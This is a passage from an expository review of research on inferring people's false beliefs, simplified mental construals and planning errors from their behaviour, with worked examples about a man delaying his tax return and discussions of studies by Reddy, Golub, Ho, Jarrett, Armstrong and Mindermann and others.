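The first sum runs over the actions the person took and is small when the model gives them high probability. The second penalises any mismatch between values and beliefs, and $\rho$ sets the size of the penalty. When there are too many situations to check, the algorithm uses a random sample.

We can do a small version of this by hand for the man with the tax return. Suppose the modeller knows his rewards, and knows that he correctly expects a 90 per cent chance of finishing if he starts tonight. Over many years, he waits 78 per cent of the time. Under noisy rationality, odds of 78 to 22 mean that waiting seems worth 1.27 more to him than starting, which makes it worth 9.55. If he believes that waiting leaves him a chance $p$ of finishing, then waiting is worth $3.8 + 7.2p$, so $p$ must be 80 per cent.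 (This uses the ordinary maximum for tomorrow's values, which are almost the same as the soft ones.)

### Why one task is not enough

That calculation depended on knowing what the man believed about starting tonight. Otherwise, the modeller can infer from his choices only that he thinks starting would raise his chances by ten percentage points. He may think they would rise from 80 to 90 per cent, or from 10 to 20. He would wait 78 per cent of the time under either belief, so the modeller can't tell whether he is an optimist or a pessimist about paperwork.

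Reddy and colleagues faced a more extreme form of this problem, because their algorithm can adjust the probability of every outcome of every action. Suppose its data show a person walking towards only one target. The algorithm can then fit the walk by assuming the person believes that every step leads straight to the target. Under that belief no step is a mistake, however aimless the walk looks. The belief that only the steps the person took lead to the target fits even better, because it also explains why the person chose them. Both beliefs are absurd, but data from a single task can't rule them out.

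One remedy is to observe the person in several tasks. If they sometimes head for the top corner and sometimes for the bottom one, the algorithm can't explain both choices by assuming that they expect the same key to take them straight to either corner. But the tasks have to differ in the right way. For the man with the tax return, it would help to offer him an accountant who, for a fee, is certain to file it. The most he would pay would show how likely he thinks he is to fail on his own. Watching him in years when the refund is larger or smaller wouldn't help, because his choice would still depend only on the difference between the two chances.

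The other remedy is to assume that the person's beliefs are not too far from the truth. Reddy and colleagues do this by supposing that the person expects each action $a$ to have the effects that some action $b$ really has:

$$\hat{T}(s'|s,a) = \sum_b T(s'|s,b)\, f(b|s,a)$$

The algorithm then only has to learn $f$, which describes how the person mixes up the actions. The model allows someone to believe that the left key moves them down, but not that it carries them across the whole map. This rules out many absurd explanations, but it also rules out cases where a person really does expect an effect that no available action has.

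They tested both remedies on a seven-by-seven grid, where a simulated user tries to reach a target with four keys but is confused about what the keys do. The algorithm was given 1,000 attempts for each target. It recovered the user's beliefs more accurately as the number of targets grew, and much more accurately when the confusion was the same everywhere than when it changed from square to square. Assuming that the user's beliefs resemble the truth also helped mainly when the confusion was the same everywhere, and had mixed effects when it varied.

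In another simulation, the user pushes an object towards a target. The keys accelerate the object, which keeps moving when the user lets go. But the user believes that the keys set the speed directly and that the object has no inertia, so the object swings back and forth around the target or flies off the map. The algorithm correctly inferred this belief.

A third simulation tested whether knowing the user's beliefs helps the modeller learn what the user wants. A standard method that assumed the user's beliefs were true could not learn the rewards of a user with scrambled keys. The same method learned the rewards accurately when given the beliefs the algorithm had recovered from other tasks. Reddy and colleagues also tried to learn the beliefs and rewards together from the same behaviour, using a variant of an earlier method. This did better than chance but much worse than learning the beliefs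 first. Their own algorithm can in principle work without known rewards, but they found that the beliefs were then usually too difficult to learn.

This approach needs tasks in which the modeller already knows what the person wants, as did the most successful method of Shah and colleagues. The simulated users also planned exactly as the algorithm assumes. These tests show that the algorithm can find false beliefs when they are the only systematic fault, but not how often that is true of people.

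### Twelve people landing a spacecraft

Reddy and colleagues tested people with Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The flags can be in nine places, so there were nine tasks with known rewards. Twelve people practised for 9 to 18 rounds, then played 45 rounds with computer assistance and 45 without it, in an order that varied between players.

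The researchers represented what players might believe with 100 versions of the game, made by randomly varying seven features of its physics, such as engine power and speed. The algorithm found which versions best explained the players' actions. Speed mattered far more than the other six features, and the players' actions best fit a game slower than the real one. Forces are weaker in a slower game, which agrees with the researchers' impression that players crashed because they underestimated gravity.

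Nobody knew the players' real beliefs, so Reddy and colleagues checked the result indirectly by using it to help the players. Whenever a player pressed a key, the program worked out where the spacecraft would have gone next in the slower game. It then fired whichever thrusters would bring the real spacecraft closest to that position and motion. This didn't require knowing where the player wanted to land.

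With this assistance, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (p < 0.0001 for each). The spacecraft's average speed fell by 30 per cent, and players went from 18 actions a minute to 84, which allowed them to steady it by switching quickly between thrusters. Players also rated their agreement with several statements from 1 to 7:

| Statement | Without assistance | With assistance |
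|---|---|---|
| I landed between the flags | 1.92 | 4.00 |
| I didn't crash | 1.17 | 3.00 |
| I enjoyed playing the game | 3.92 | 5.92 |
| I intuitively understood the physics of the game | 4.58 | 6.00 |
| My actions were carried out | 4.83 | 5.50 |
| My intended actions were carried out | 2.75 | 5.25 |

The last two rows show that when the program overrode players' keys, they felt much more strongly that it was doing what they intended. Their agreement that it carried out their actions did not change significantly. We would expect this if players press a key to get a particular result and are wrong about which key gives it.

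We would also expect this result if the players just react too slowly. A player may know exactly how fast the spacecraft falls and still fire the engine a third of a second late. The algorithm cannot represent a delay, so it would have to explain the late firing as a belief in a slower game. Reddy and colleagues mention that their method, unlike an earlier one for brain-controlled devices, does not assume delayed feedback, but they don't test whether a delay could account for their result.

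The success of the assistance doesn't settle whether the players held false beliefs, because it made the spacecraft move more slowly, which would help anyone with slow reactions whatever they believed. The study had no condition in which the spacecraft was slower but the program ignored beliefs. The similarity between players doesn't settle the question either. The program assisted each person with a model trained on earlier players, and a model trained afterwards on that person's own games came out the same. This could be because the twelve players shared a misconception about gravity, or because they all had ordinary human reaction times.

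Reddy and colleagues themselves suggest that players may instead know the real physics but lack the mental resources to plan with it, and so plan with a simpler version. Researchers could test this by pausing the game and asking players where the spacecraft will be a second later. A player with a false belief should get this wrong even with plenty of time to think.

### Monkeys steering a cursor

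Golub, Yu and Chase (2015) studied delay directly in two monkeys. In *Internal models for interpreting neural population activity during sensorimotor control*, they recorded tens of neurons in each monkey's motor cortex and used the activity to move a cursor on a screen. They had written the rule that turned this activity into movement, so they knew the true dynamics exactly. The monkeys hit nearly every target, usually in under a second, but the cursor sometimes took a roundabout path.

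The monkeys' brains took about a tenth of a second to respond to what appeared on the screen. Yet their commands pointed most accurately at the target when the researchers measured from the cursor's current position. If the monkeys had ignored the delay, they would have aimed from where the cursor had been a tenth of a second earlier, so they must have been predicting its movement before they could see it.

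Golub and colleagues then estimated the rule behind these predictions, assuming that a monkey always aims straight at the target from where it thinks the cursor is. On trials they had not used for the estimate, the difference between the monkey's rule and the real one explained 70 per cent of the aiming error in one monkey and 59 per cent in the other. Even when the cursor did not move straight to the target, the neural activity would usually have sent it there directly if the monkey's rule had been correct.

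The researchers considered two other explanations for the monkeys' errors. One was that the monkeys knew the real rule but couldn't produce the neural activity it required. However, they could move the cursor in practically every direction, with gaps of less than a quarter of a degree. The other was that the monkeys' commands were correct and noise distorted them in a way that the estimated rule happened to cancel out. In simulations with noise like that in the recordings, the estimated rule made the errors look larger, whereas in the real data it made them look smaller.

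In 36 sessions with one of the monkeys, the researchers changed the real rule partway through. The monkey's estimated rule gradually moved towards the new one, then moved back when the original returned. This is good evidence for putting the bias in the world model, because experience should change a belief but not a fixed fault in planning. Some mismatch between the estimated and real rules remained even after the monkey had adapted. The mismatch was stable during ordinary trials, which suggests that a false belief can survive a lot of practice when it does little harm.

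The experiment is less encouraging for a modeller who can only watch what someone does. When Golub and colleagues estimated the monkeys' rule from the cursor's movements instead of from the neurons, the estimated rule no longer explained the errors. They conclude that they might not have found the mismatch from behaviour alone. The cursor moved in two dimensions, and many patterns of neural activity could produce the same movement, so the movements left out most of the evidence about the monkeys' beliefs.

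### Inferring beliefs and rewards together

Reddy and colleagues had to know what people wanted in order to infer what they believed, and Golub and colleagues knew which target the monkey was trying to reach. In *inverse rational control*, a method from neuroscience, the modeller infers both goals and beliefs from the same behaviour. The modeller assumes that an animal acts optimally given its own goals and its own, possibly mistaken, beliefs about the task.

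Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, tested this approach on a simulated animal that looks for food in two boxes. Food appears and disappears at random, and the animal can't see inside. The colour of each box gives an unreliable hint, so the animal has to keep estimating how likely each box is to contain food. It can open a box or walk, which both subtract from its total reward, or rest in the middle, which adds a little.

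The animal knows how the task works but has the probabilities wrong. In each time step, food has a 15 per cent chance of appearing in the first box when the box is empty, and a 5 per cent chance of disappearing when it is there. The animal believes these chances are 20 and 10 per cent. Three steps after emptying the box, if it hasn't looked at the colour, it would put the chance of new food at 44 per cent, when the true chance is 37 per cent. It may therefore come back too soon. A modeller who assumed that it knew the real chances might conclude that it doesn't mind walking.

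Wu and colleagues avoid this by estimating the believed chances along with the costs and rewards. Their algorithm guesses all these numbers, then uses them to infer what the animal probably believed about the boxes at each moment. It then adjusts the numbers to make the animal's actions more probable, and repeats. They report that it recovered both the animal's model of the task and its rewards. *Rational thoughts in neural codes* (Wu, Kwon and colleagues, 2020) extends the approach to interpret neural activity as well as behaviour.

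The two-box task has only a few locations and actions. Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, extended the method to continuous movement. In their task, a firefly blinks somewhere on the ground, and the animal has to travel to that spot and stop. There are no landmarks, so the animal must use the apparent motion of the ground to judge how far it has travelled. An animal that misjudges its speed will stop in the wrong place even if it steers perfectly by its estimate. Kwon and colleagues call such behaviour "rational but not optimal".

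They first trained a neural network to simulate animals that act optimally given any combination of beliefs and rewards within a certain range. They could then search for the simulated animal whose behaviour best matched what they observed. After about 500 fireflies, the estimated beliefs and rewards were close to the true ones.

Joint inference seems to have worked much better for Kwon and colleagues than in Reddy and colleagues' simulations, but Kwon and colleagues had an easier problem. They had to find only a handful of numbers, and they knew the form of the physics that the animal believed in. Reddy and colleagues' grid allowed a separate belief about every key in every square. Whether joint inference succeeds therefore depends heavily on how much the modeller assumes about what a person could believe.

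It also depends on the assumption that animals plan optimally. Both studies used simulated animals that planned as the method assumes, apart from some noise in the foraging animal's choices. If a real animal had a systematic planning error, the method would have to attribute it to a false belief or an unusual want, since it can adjust only beliefs and wants. The reviewers of Kwon and colleagues' paper for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, liked the idea, but two considered the paper borderline because it contained no data from real animals or people.

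### Optimal inference from a bad model

Some neuroscientists want to explain mental illness in the same way. In *Optimal inference with suboptimal models*, Schwartenbeck, FitzGerald and colleagues (2015) prefer to explain harmful behaviour by a bad model of the world rather than by bad reasoning, partly because this is more informative. Measuring how far a patient falls short of the best possible behaviour doesn't show why, and two patients may fall equally short for different reasons.

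They illustrate this with a game in which a player can accept a small offer of between 9 and 35 pence or wait for 80 pence. The small offer may disappear while the player waits, leaving them with nothing. As the game goes on, the small offer becomes more likely to disappear and the large offer becomes less likely to arrive. In simulations, a player who underestimates the risk of losing the small offer waits too long, much as an overconfident gambler would. A player who overestimates it accepts too early.

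A player may also accept early because of what Schwartenbeck and colleagues call low *precision*, meaning little confidence that a plan will succeed. Such a player behaves more erratically, so the timing of their acceptances varies more. The researchers suggest that low precision may lead to impulsive choices in addiction, while pessimism about the risk may lead to similar choices in obsessive compulsive disorder. A therapist would want to treat the two causes differently. This part of the work is based entirely on simulations, and the researchers present it as hypotheses to test on patients.

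Precision plays the same role as $\beta$ in noisy rationality. Earlier sections treated $\beta$ as part of the planner, but here precision is a belief that the player updates at every step. The player's wants are in the model too, because the theory represents a goal as an outcome that the player expects to reach. The drawback of defining "model" this broadly is that almost any bias will count as a fault in the model, just as almost any bias counted as a fault in the planner under Chan and colleagues' broad definition of "planner".

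Schwartenbeck and colleagues also appeal to the *complete class theorem*. As they explain it, any behaviour that a loss function can describe is optimal for someone with suitable prior beliefs. They take this as a reason to look for the beliefs behind every disorder. But it also means that finding such beliefs is no evidence that the person has them, since a modeller could find some for any behaviour. A review of this research, *Bayesian inferences about the self (and others)*, raises the problem and argues that in some people the reasoning itself must be broken, with dementia and drug-induced psychosis as likely examples.

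Experimenters can reduce this freedom by controlling what people know. Acerbi, Vijayakumar and Wolpert (2014), in *On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference*, showed participants the relevant probabilities on every trial, so nobody had to learn or remember them. People's answers still varied. The paper traces this mainly to participants misjudging the probabilities in front of them and reaching decisions inconsistently. Better information would therefore have removed only some of the error.

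The two kinds of fault can also depend on each other. In six experiments for *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019) asked people to judge the average tilt of a set of striped patterns. They concluded that people allow for the noise in what they see but not for the noise they add when they combine several pieces of information, and that this blindness causes systematic errors. Someone with this problem has a false belief about their own reasoning, one that would be true if their reasoning were better.

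## The case that people plan in a simplified picture of their own making

Reddy and colleagues mentioned that their players might have known the spacecraft's real physics but planned with a simpler version. Cognitive scientists have since developed a theory of this kind, in which a person has two pictures of a task. One contains everything they know about it. The other is a *construal*, a simplified picture that they form in order to plan, and they plan well within it.

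People can know a fact but leave it out of their construal to save effort. They then act as though the fact were false, so the omission looks like a misbelief. The error appears in their picture of the world, but its cause is the effort of planning. A modeller who has to treat the bias as only a false belief or only a planning error will get part of this wrong.

### Trading detail for effort

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, give the example of someone pulling a coffee table across a living room. If the person doesn't think about the couch, they will make a good plan for a room without one, but they will back into the couch. If they ignore an object far from their path, they lose nothing and have less to keep in mind.

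Ho and colleagues treat a task as a collection of separate causes and effects, such as being stopped by the couch. A construal $c$ is a selection of these. The person works out the plan $\pi_c$ that would be best if only the selected effects existed, then carries it out in the real task, where it earns $U(\pi_c)$. The value of the construal is

$$\text{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|$$

where $|c|$ is the number of details it contains. The theory, which they call *value-guided construal*, predicts that people tend to form the construals with the highest value.

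Suppose the man with the tax return simplifies his task by ignoring the possibility that documents are missing. He then expects to be able to finish tomorrow whatever he does tonight, so starting seems worth 9 and waiting seems worth 11. He waits, which in the real task leaves him 0.88 worse off than starting would. If the effort of keeping missing documents in mind is as bad for him as losing 1, he is still better off with the simpler picture. But if the refund were worth 20 to him instead of 10, waiting would leave him 4.48 worse off, so he should account for missing documents and start tonight.

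### What people noticed in a maze

Ho and colleagues tested the theory with mazes in which people moved a dot across an 11-by-11 grid. Each maze had fixed walls in the centre and seven obstacles that changed from maze to maze. A construal could include any combination of these seven, which gives 128 construals. For each one, a program worked out the best plan and tried it in the real maze, subtracting 1 point for every step and 1 for every obstacle in the construal. The researchers assumed so little noise in people's choice of construal that adding one useless obstacle made a construal about 22,000 times less likely to be chosen.

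In the first experiment, 161 people solved twelve mazes and rated how aware they had been of each obstacle. They gave higher ratings to the obstacles that the theory predicted they would include in their mental picture of the maze. On a scale from 0 to 1, awareness rose by about 0.13 for each standard deviation increase in the predicted probability of inclusion. However, how close a person had passed to an obstacle predicted their awareness of it even better.

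The researchers therefore designed four mazes with obstacles that mattered for choosing a route but were far from the best route. The obstacles disappeared once a person started moving, so people had to plan beforehand. Afterwards, 78 people saw pairs of obstacles and picked the one they thought had been in the maze. The odds of a correct answer nearly doubled for each standard deviation increase in the predicted probability, and distance from the person's path now made little difference.

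People might remember an obstacle because they looked at it or moved around it, rather than because they planned with it. To test this, Ho and colleagues had one group look at the same mazes while waiting for a red dot to appear, and another follow a trail of crumbs along an earlier participant's route. After the researchers accounted for what these two groups remembered, the theory still helped explain what the planners remembered. In another version, people had to point at an obstacle with the mouse to see it, and they spent more time on the obstacles the theory predicted they would include in their simplified picture.

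In older theories, people keep the full picture and save effort by searching less of it, for example by pruning unpromising branches from a tree of possible moves. They might then remember the obstacles they came across while searching. Ho and colleagues simulated two search methods of this kind and considered eight other explanations, such as distance from the goal. On every measure, value-guided construal was one of the two predictors whose removal most worsened the fit.

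These experiments don't show how people find a good construal. The program solved the maze 128 times before selecting what to leave out, and a person who could do that wouldn't need to simplify the maze. Ho and colleagues therefore present the program as a standard to compare people against, not as a description of how people think.

Attention may be part of the answer. *How attention simplifies mental representations for planning* (da Silva Castanheira, He and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed these data and added an eye-tracking experiment. People tended to notice useless obstacles next to useful ones, and to miss useful obstacles surrounded by useless ones. Averaging each obstacle's predicted importance with that of its neighbours improved predictions in all three datasets, as if people's attention were a spotlight a few squares wide. Some details therefore get into the picture because of where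 they are, whether or not they are worth the effort.

### Estimating what a driver leaves out

Ho and colleagues could ask people what they had noticed, but a modeller who only observes behaviour has to infer it. Banerjee and colleagues call this problem *attention-aware inverse planning*, and they propose a method for it in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*. Their method allows for habits of attention as well as the value of a construal. Someone who learned to drive in North Dakota will probably look out for ice, while someone from southern California may not. The probability that a driver in situation $s$ forms construal $C$ is

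$$P(C|s) \propto e^{\text{VOR}(s,C) + \sum_i \lambda_i \phi_i(s,C)}$$

In their grid task, $\phi_i$ counts the objects of type $i$ in the construal, such as ice patches, and $\lambda_i$ is the driver's bias towards noticing them. If $\lambda$ for ice is −10, the driver will usually include an ice patch in the construal only when knowing about it is worth more than 11 points. Ten points offset the bias, and one offsets the usual penalty for adding a detail.

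In this task, a simulated driver earns 100 points for reaching the goal, loses 10 for hitting a traffic cone and 100 for hitting a parked car. On ice, the car has a 40 per cent chance of slipping sideways. In one scene with two ice patches, an optimal driver avoids both. A driver with a bias of −10 crosses only the first, and one with a bias of −100 crosses both and risks hitting parked cars.

The modeller knows the rewards and sees the driver's route $\zeta$, but not the construal, so the method adds up the possibilities:

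$$P(\zeta|\lambda) = \sum_C P(C|s_1) \prod_t \pi_C(a_t|s_t)$$

Each term multiplies the chance that the driver formed a particular picture at the start by the chance that someone with that picture would take the observed actions. The modeller then looks for the biases that make the observed routes most probable.

Banerjee and colleagues tested this on 1,000 simulated drivers, with 125 routes for each. They recovered the drivers' biases about ice and cones well, but recovered those about parked cars less accurately. The consequences of overlooking a parked car are so serious that drivers usually notice it whatever their bias, so drivers with different biases behave alike. The biases with the most serious consequences can therefore be the hardest to measure.

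They also tried to explain one driver's neglect of ice with standard inverse reinforcement learning. They gave the method the correct rewards and let it add a bonus for driving on ice, adjust the discount factor and add noise. The original driver crossed two ice patches about equally often. The inferred driver mostly avoided the second patch and sometimes failed to reach the goal. This example shows that changing the rewards can fail to reproduce an error of attention. It does not show how often this happens, because the researchers picked the scene to demonstrate the problem.

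They then applied their method to ten traffic scenes recorded by Waymo, the driverless car company. A program drove one car while the others followed their recorded paths. In each construal the program could see only one other vehicle. The biases concerned whether that vehicle was ahead, which way it was heading and whether it was on a collision course. The researchers estimated the biases of 215 simulated drivers from 80 short drives each, or about 12 minutes of driving, and report that the estimates were reliable.

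The method has not yet been tested on human drivers. The simulated drivers all formed construals exactly as the method assumes and kept the same construal for a whole drive, whereas a person who suddenly notices a lorry would change theirs. The modeller also has to know the rewards in advance, as in Reddy and colleagues' most successful tests.

### Separate parameters for knowledge and decisions

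Attention-aware inverse planning attributes every systematic mistake to the driver's picture of the road. Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar (2021), in *Inverse Decision Modeling*, instead use separate parameters for limits on knowledge and limits on decisions. The flexibility parameter sets how reliably a person chooses the better action, much like $\beta$ in noisy rationality. Optimism sets how far their picture of the world leans towards versions in which they do well, much like the optimism formula in Chan and colleagues' catalogue. Adaptivity, the last parameter, describes how people respond to surprising changes in their own beliefs, which affects how much evidence they want before deciding.

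They illustrate this with a simulated doctor who has to decide whether a patient is ill. Half of the patients are ill, and each test costs 1 and is right 70 per cent of the time. A correct diagnosis earns 10 and a wrong one loses 36. An unbiased doctor diagnoses illness after three positive tests, when the probability of illness is 93 per cent. Two biased doctors diagnose it after two, when the probability is only 84 per cent. One has a misbelief, because he thinks the tests are more informative than they are. The other interprets the tests correctly but makes a planning error by deciding too soon.

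Standard inverse reinforcement learning can't tell these doctors apart, because it attributes both mistakes to what they want. For both doctors, a wrong diagnosis is actually 3.6 times as bad as a correct one is good. The method estimates this ratio at about 2.7 for the first doctor and 2.6 for the second, each with an uncertainty of about 0.3. Jarrett and colleagues could distinguish the two biases from 1,000 simulated cases, but only because they gave their method the true rewards.

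Jarrett and colleagues also used records of 1,737 patients from a study of Alzheimer's disease to estimate how optimistic doctors were when deciding whether to order a brain scan. The doctors seemed less optimistic about patients over 75 than about patients in general. To get this result, the researchers had to assume what the doctors wanted. They set a penalty of 1 for a scan and a reward of 2.5 for becoming more than 90 per cent certain of the patient's condition. With other values, they could have estimated a different level of optimism from the same records. They describe their parameters as an "as-if" interpretation of behaviour and make no claim about what happens in a doctor's head.

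### How a poor model can favour a short horizon

Limits on knowledge and limits on decisions may also be related. In *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) show that a planner with an inaccurate model can do better by looking less far ahead. They distinguish the discount factor used to evaluate a policy, $\gamma_e$, from the one the planner uses, $\gamma$. Using a $\gamma$ lower than $\gamma_e$ saves computation, which is the only reason to do it if the model is accurate. It can also produce a better policy if the planner has estimated the model from limited data.

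This happens because a planner that looks further ahead has more policies to choose from. At $\gamma = 0$, only the immediate reward matters, so the same policy is best whatever the dynamics are (unless there are ties). As $\gamma$ rises, more policies could be best under some dynamics. In a task with ten situations and two actions, at least 256 of the 1,024 policies can be best when $\gamma$ is high enough. With so many candidates and so little data, the planner may choose one that looks good only by chance.

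Jiang and colleagues prove a limit on how much value the planner can lose. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\text{loss} \le \frac{\gamma_e - \gamma}{(1-\gamma_e)(1-\gamma)}R + \frac{2R}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi|}{\delta}}$$

Here $R$ is the largest possible reward, $n$ is the number of times the planner has observed each action in each situation, and $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of situations and actions. $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies that could be best at the chosen $\gamma$. The first term is the loss from being short-sighted, which disappears when $\gamma = \gamma_e$. The second is the loss from relying on a poor model. It contains a factor, $1/(1-\gamma)^2$, that is a hundred times larger at $\gamma = 0.99$ than at 0.9. More data shrinks the second loss, so the planner can benefit from looking further ahead. In simulations with 1,000 random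 tasks, the best $\gamma$ was often below the true 0.99, and it tended to rise as the planner got more data.

Lefebvre and Durand (2024) consider the earlier limits loose and, in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, derive new ones that depend on the structure of the task. Their results suggest that short horizons may be especially useful when a planner can see only part of the situation. The best horizon can also vary within a task. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes a program that learns more efficiently by looking further ahead where its model is more accurate.

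This research is about programs, but it suggests that people's myopia could be a sensible response to a poor world model. Noisy foresight can also make a patient person appear to discount the future. If the man with the tax return is short-sighted because his world model is poor, he should look further ahead in tasks he knows well, and better information should make him less myopic. If he is equally short-sighted about everything, a fault in his planner is more likely.

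### Whether people know what they leave out

If people plan in simplified pictures, they should know facts that they leave out of their plans, and they should use those facts when the stakes rise. This would distinguish a construal from a false belief. Suppose the refund is worth 20. The man who left missing documents out of his picture should now start tonight, but a man who really believes that waiting leaves him an 80 per cent chance would still wait, because starting seems worth 16.38 to him and waiting 16.76.

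The maze experiments are only weak evidence that people know what they leave out. Every obstacle was visible, but someone who couldn't remember one may never have noticed it.

*Environmental stochasticity reduces human planning effort* (Lei, Olieslagers and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, because the researchers told people the relevant facts. Their 300 participants chose left or right through a branching tree of treasure chests, each labelled with a number of points. For one group, some chests paid a random amount instead of the number on the label. For another, the chests ahead could change after each move. For the last, pressing left sometimes moved the player right, and vice versa. Participants knew how likely these events were and had to confirm the level of randomness before each block of games. Yet the models that best fit their choices left this randomness out of their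 planning.

With the random chests, this simplification does little harm. The randomness shrinks the expected difference between any two paths by the same proportion, so someone who ignores it can still find the best path. The reversed moves are a better test because they can change which branch is best. A branch with one excellent path and many poor ones is worth less if the player may be pushed off the excellent path. Models that ignored the randomness fit best with reversed moves too.

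People did respond to the randomness in another way. The more random the game was, the less time they spent thinking before their first move, and the less closely their choices followed the values in the model. This supports the idea that people save effort when planning is less useful. But it also means they don't always plan well within their simplified picture, because both the picture and the quality of their choices change.

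Lei and colleagues found no sign that people look less far ahead when the world is harder to predict. Models in which people looked equally far ahead at every level of randomness, but chose more noisily as it increased, fit better than models in which they looked less far ahead. This doesn't count strongly against the idea that myopia comes from a poor world model, because more data could not have removed the randomness in the study.

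Neither Lei and colleagues nor Ho and colleagues raised the reward while keeping the task the same, so we don't know whether people use the missing facts when the stakes rise. An experiment to test this would need to ask people for their estimates before and after raising the reward, as well as record their choices. A change in choice alone wouldn't be enough evidence, because the man who wrongly believes he has an 80 per cent chance would also start tonight if the refund were worth more than about 24.

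### Whether the theory can explain anything

One objection is that a theory like this can explain any mistake. A modeller can find a detail that would have prevented the mistake, then suppose that the person left it out because it took too much effort to keep in mind. Biases in attention give the modeller even more freedom. The complete class theorem raised the same problem for false beliefs.

Ho and colleagues' experiments are a good reply. The researchers registered their predictions in advance, with the penalty for representing each obstacle and the amount of noise fixed, and compared them with what people remembered and where they pointed the mouse. A modeller who invented a construal to explain someone's route would have no reason to expect it to match these other measurements.

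The theory's predictions can be tested, and da Silva Castanheira and colleagues found that some were wrong. Besides the effect of neighbouring obstacles, they found that people solved mazes faster when their awareness differed more from the theory's predictions. This is surprising if people form construals to make planning easier. They suggest this may be partly because some mazes had most of their useful obstacles on one side, which made them easier to solve. Adding a spotlight of attention to the theory improves its predictions, but each such addition also makes the theory more flexible and so harder to refute.

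The reply works best when researchers can list in advance everything a person might leave out. They can do this for a maze with seven obstacles, but nobody can list everything a man might forget about his tax return. A modeller who sees only that he waited can always think of another thing he might have forgotten. To find out what was missing from his picture, the modeller would need other evidence, such as what he says he was thinking about or which papers he looked at before he gave up for the evening.

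## The case that behaviour cannot tell the two apart

A modeller who sees only that a man put off his tax return could explain the delay by a forgotten detail, a false belief or short-sighted planning. Watching him for more years may not help, because these explanations can predict the same behaviour. Computer scientists and economists have proved several results about when this happens and what other data would help.

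### Rewriting a false belief as a faulty planner

Shah told Filan that a planner could receive the true picture of the world, distort it and plan with the distorted version. A similar construction works for any false belief. Suppose a person plans perfectly, with the ideal planner $D^*$, from a false world model $\hat{T}$. We can define another planner

$$D'(T, r) = D^*(\hat{T}, r)$$

which ignores the picture it receives and uses $\hat{T}$ every time. Someone with this planner and a perfectly accurate world model will do the same thing in every situation, whatever they want. We have turned a misbelief into a planning error without changing any behaviour.

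We can often go the other way too. When the man's discount factor is 0.5, waiting seems worth 0.40 more to him than starting. It seems worth 0.40 more to a man with a discount factor of 0.9 who believes that waiting leaves him a 68 per cent chance of finishing. Under noisy rationality with $\beta = 1$, both men wait 60 per cent of the time. (One can even read the discount factor itself as a belief, since multiplying a reward by 0.9 has the same effect as expecting a 10 per cent chance that it never comes.)

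But some planning errors have no equivalent misbelief. Suppose that tomorrow the return is ready to submit, and the man takes the evening off anyway. Finishing is worth 10 to him, resting is worth 2, and nothing else depends on the choice. No belief about what happens next could justify resting, so either his planner is at fault or the modeller is wrong about what he wants. A faulty planner can therefore produce all the behaviour that misbeliefs can, and some that they can't. This makes the planner a more flexible place to put a bias, but it isn't evidence that people's biases are really planning errors.

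### Any behaviour fits any wants

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) use "planner" to mean everything that connects a reward function to behaviour, including beliefs. They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function. The one-line proof is to choose the planner that returns the observed policy whatever the rewards are.

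If the modeller knows that a person plans perfectly, the remaining ambiguity is less serious. Behaviour can't reveal the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward doesn't change which choices are best, but this hardly matters. Other ambiguities disappear once the modeller has watched the person in enough different environments. When the planner is unknown, more environments may not help, because a planner that can be any function can contain separate instructions for each environment.

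A helper who acts on the wrong reward function can do a lot of damage. The person's behaviour is compatible with both a reward function $r$ and its negative, $-r$. Suppose the helper chooses a policy on the person's behalf. If the person's reward function is $r$, they lose the difference between the best possible result and the result of that policy. If it is $-r$, they lose the difference between the policy's result and the worst possible result under $r$. These two losses add up to the difference between best and worst, so at least one of them must be half of it or more. Armstrong and Mindermann use a general version of this result to show that a helper who knows only someone's behaviour can never rule out causing at least half of the greatest possible loss.

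Their theorem is about separating what a person wants from everything else. A modeller who somehow knew the wants would still have to divide the rest into beliefs and planning, and could always use $D'$ to move a misbelief into the planner.

### Whether the simplest explanation is the right one

When there are too many explanations, scientists usually prefer simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of something. They give three absurd explanations that fit any policy. The table applies them to the man with the tax return.

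| Planner | Reward function | What it implies about him |
|---|---|---|
| Always returns the observed policy | 0 for everything | He wants nothing and acts by reflex |
| Picks the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | He wants to do exactly what he does |
| Picks the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever he does, 0 for anything else | He hates everything he does |

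A program for any of these absurd explanations needs the policy and a few extra lines. No explanation can be much shorter than the policy, because running its planner on its reward function has to produce that policy. The absurd explanations are therefore among the simplest available.

Preferring simpler explanations doesn't rule out the reversed explanation either, that people want to avoid everything they work for. Its program is about as long as the one for the sensible explanation, because the only changes are to make every reward negative and have the planner reverse the signs again before it starts.

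Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that a sensible explanation is longer than the absurd ones. Their example is *anchoring*, in which an irrelevant number influences a judgement. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account of a person would have to give the strength of this effect in every situation, and explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and some participants in a study of a famous puzzle about risk changed their minds about the rational answer after hearing an argument. Choosing a sensible explanation therefore seems to require information that isn't in the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann present this as a conjecture, and admit that complexity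 depends on the programming language, since somebody could invent one in which the sensible explanation is a single character.

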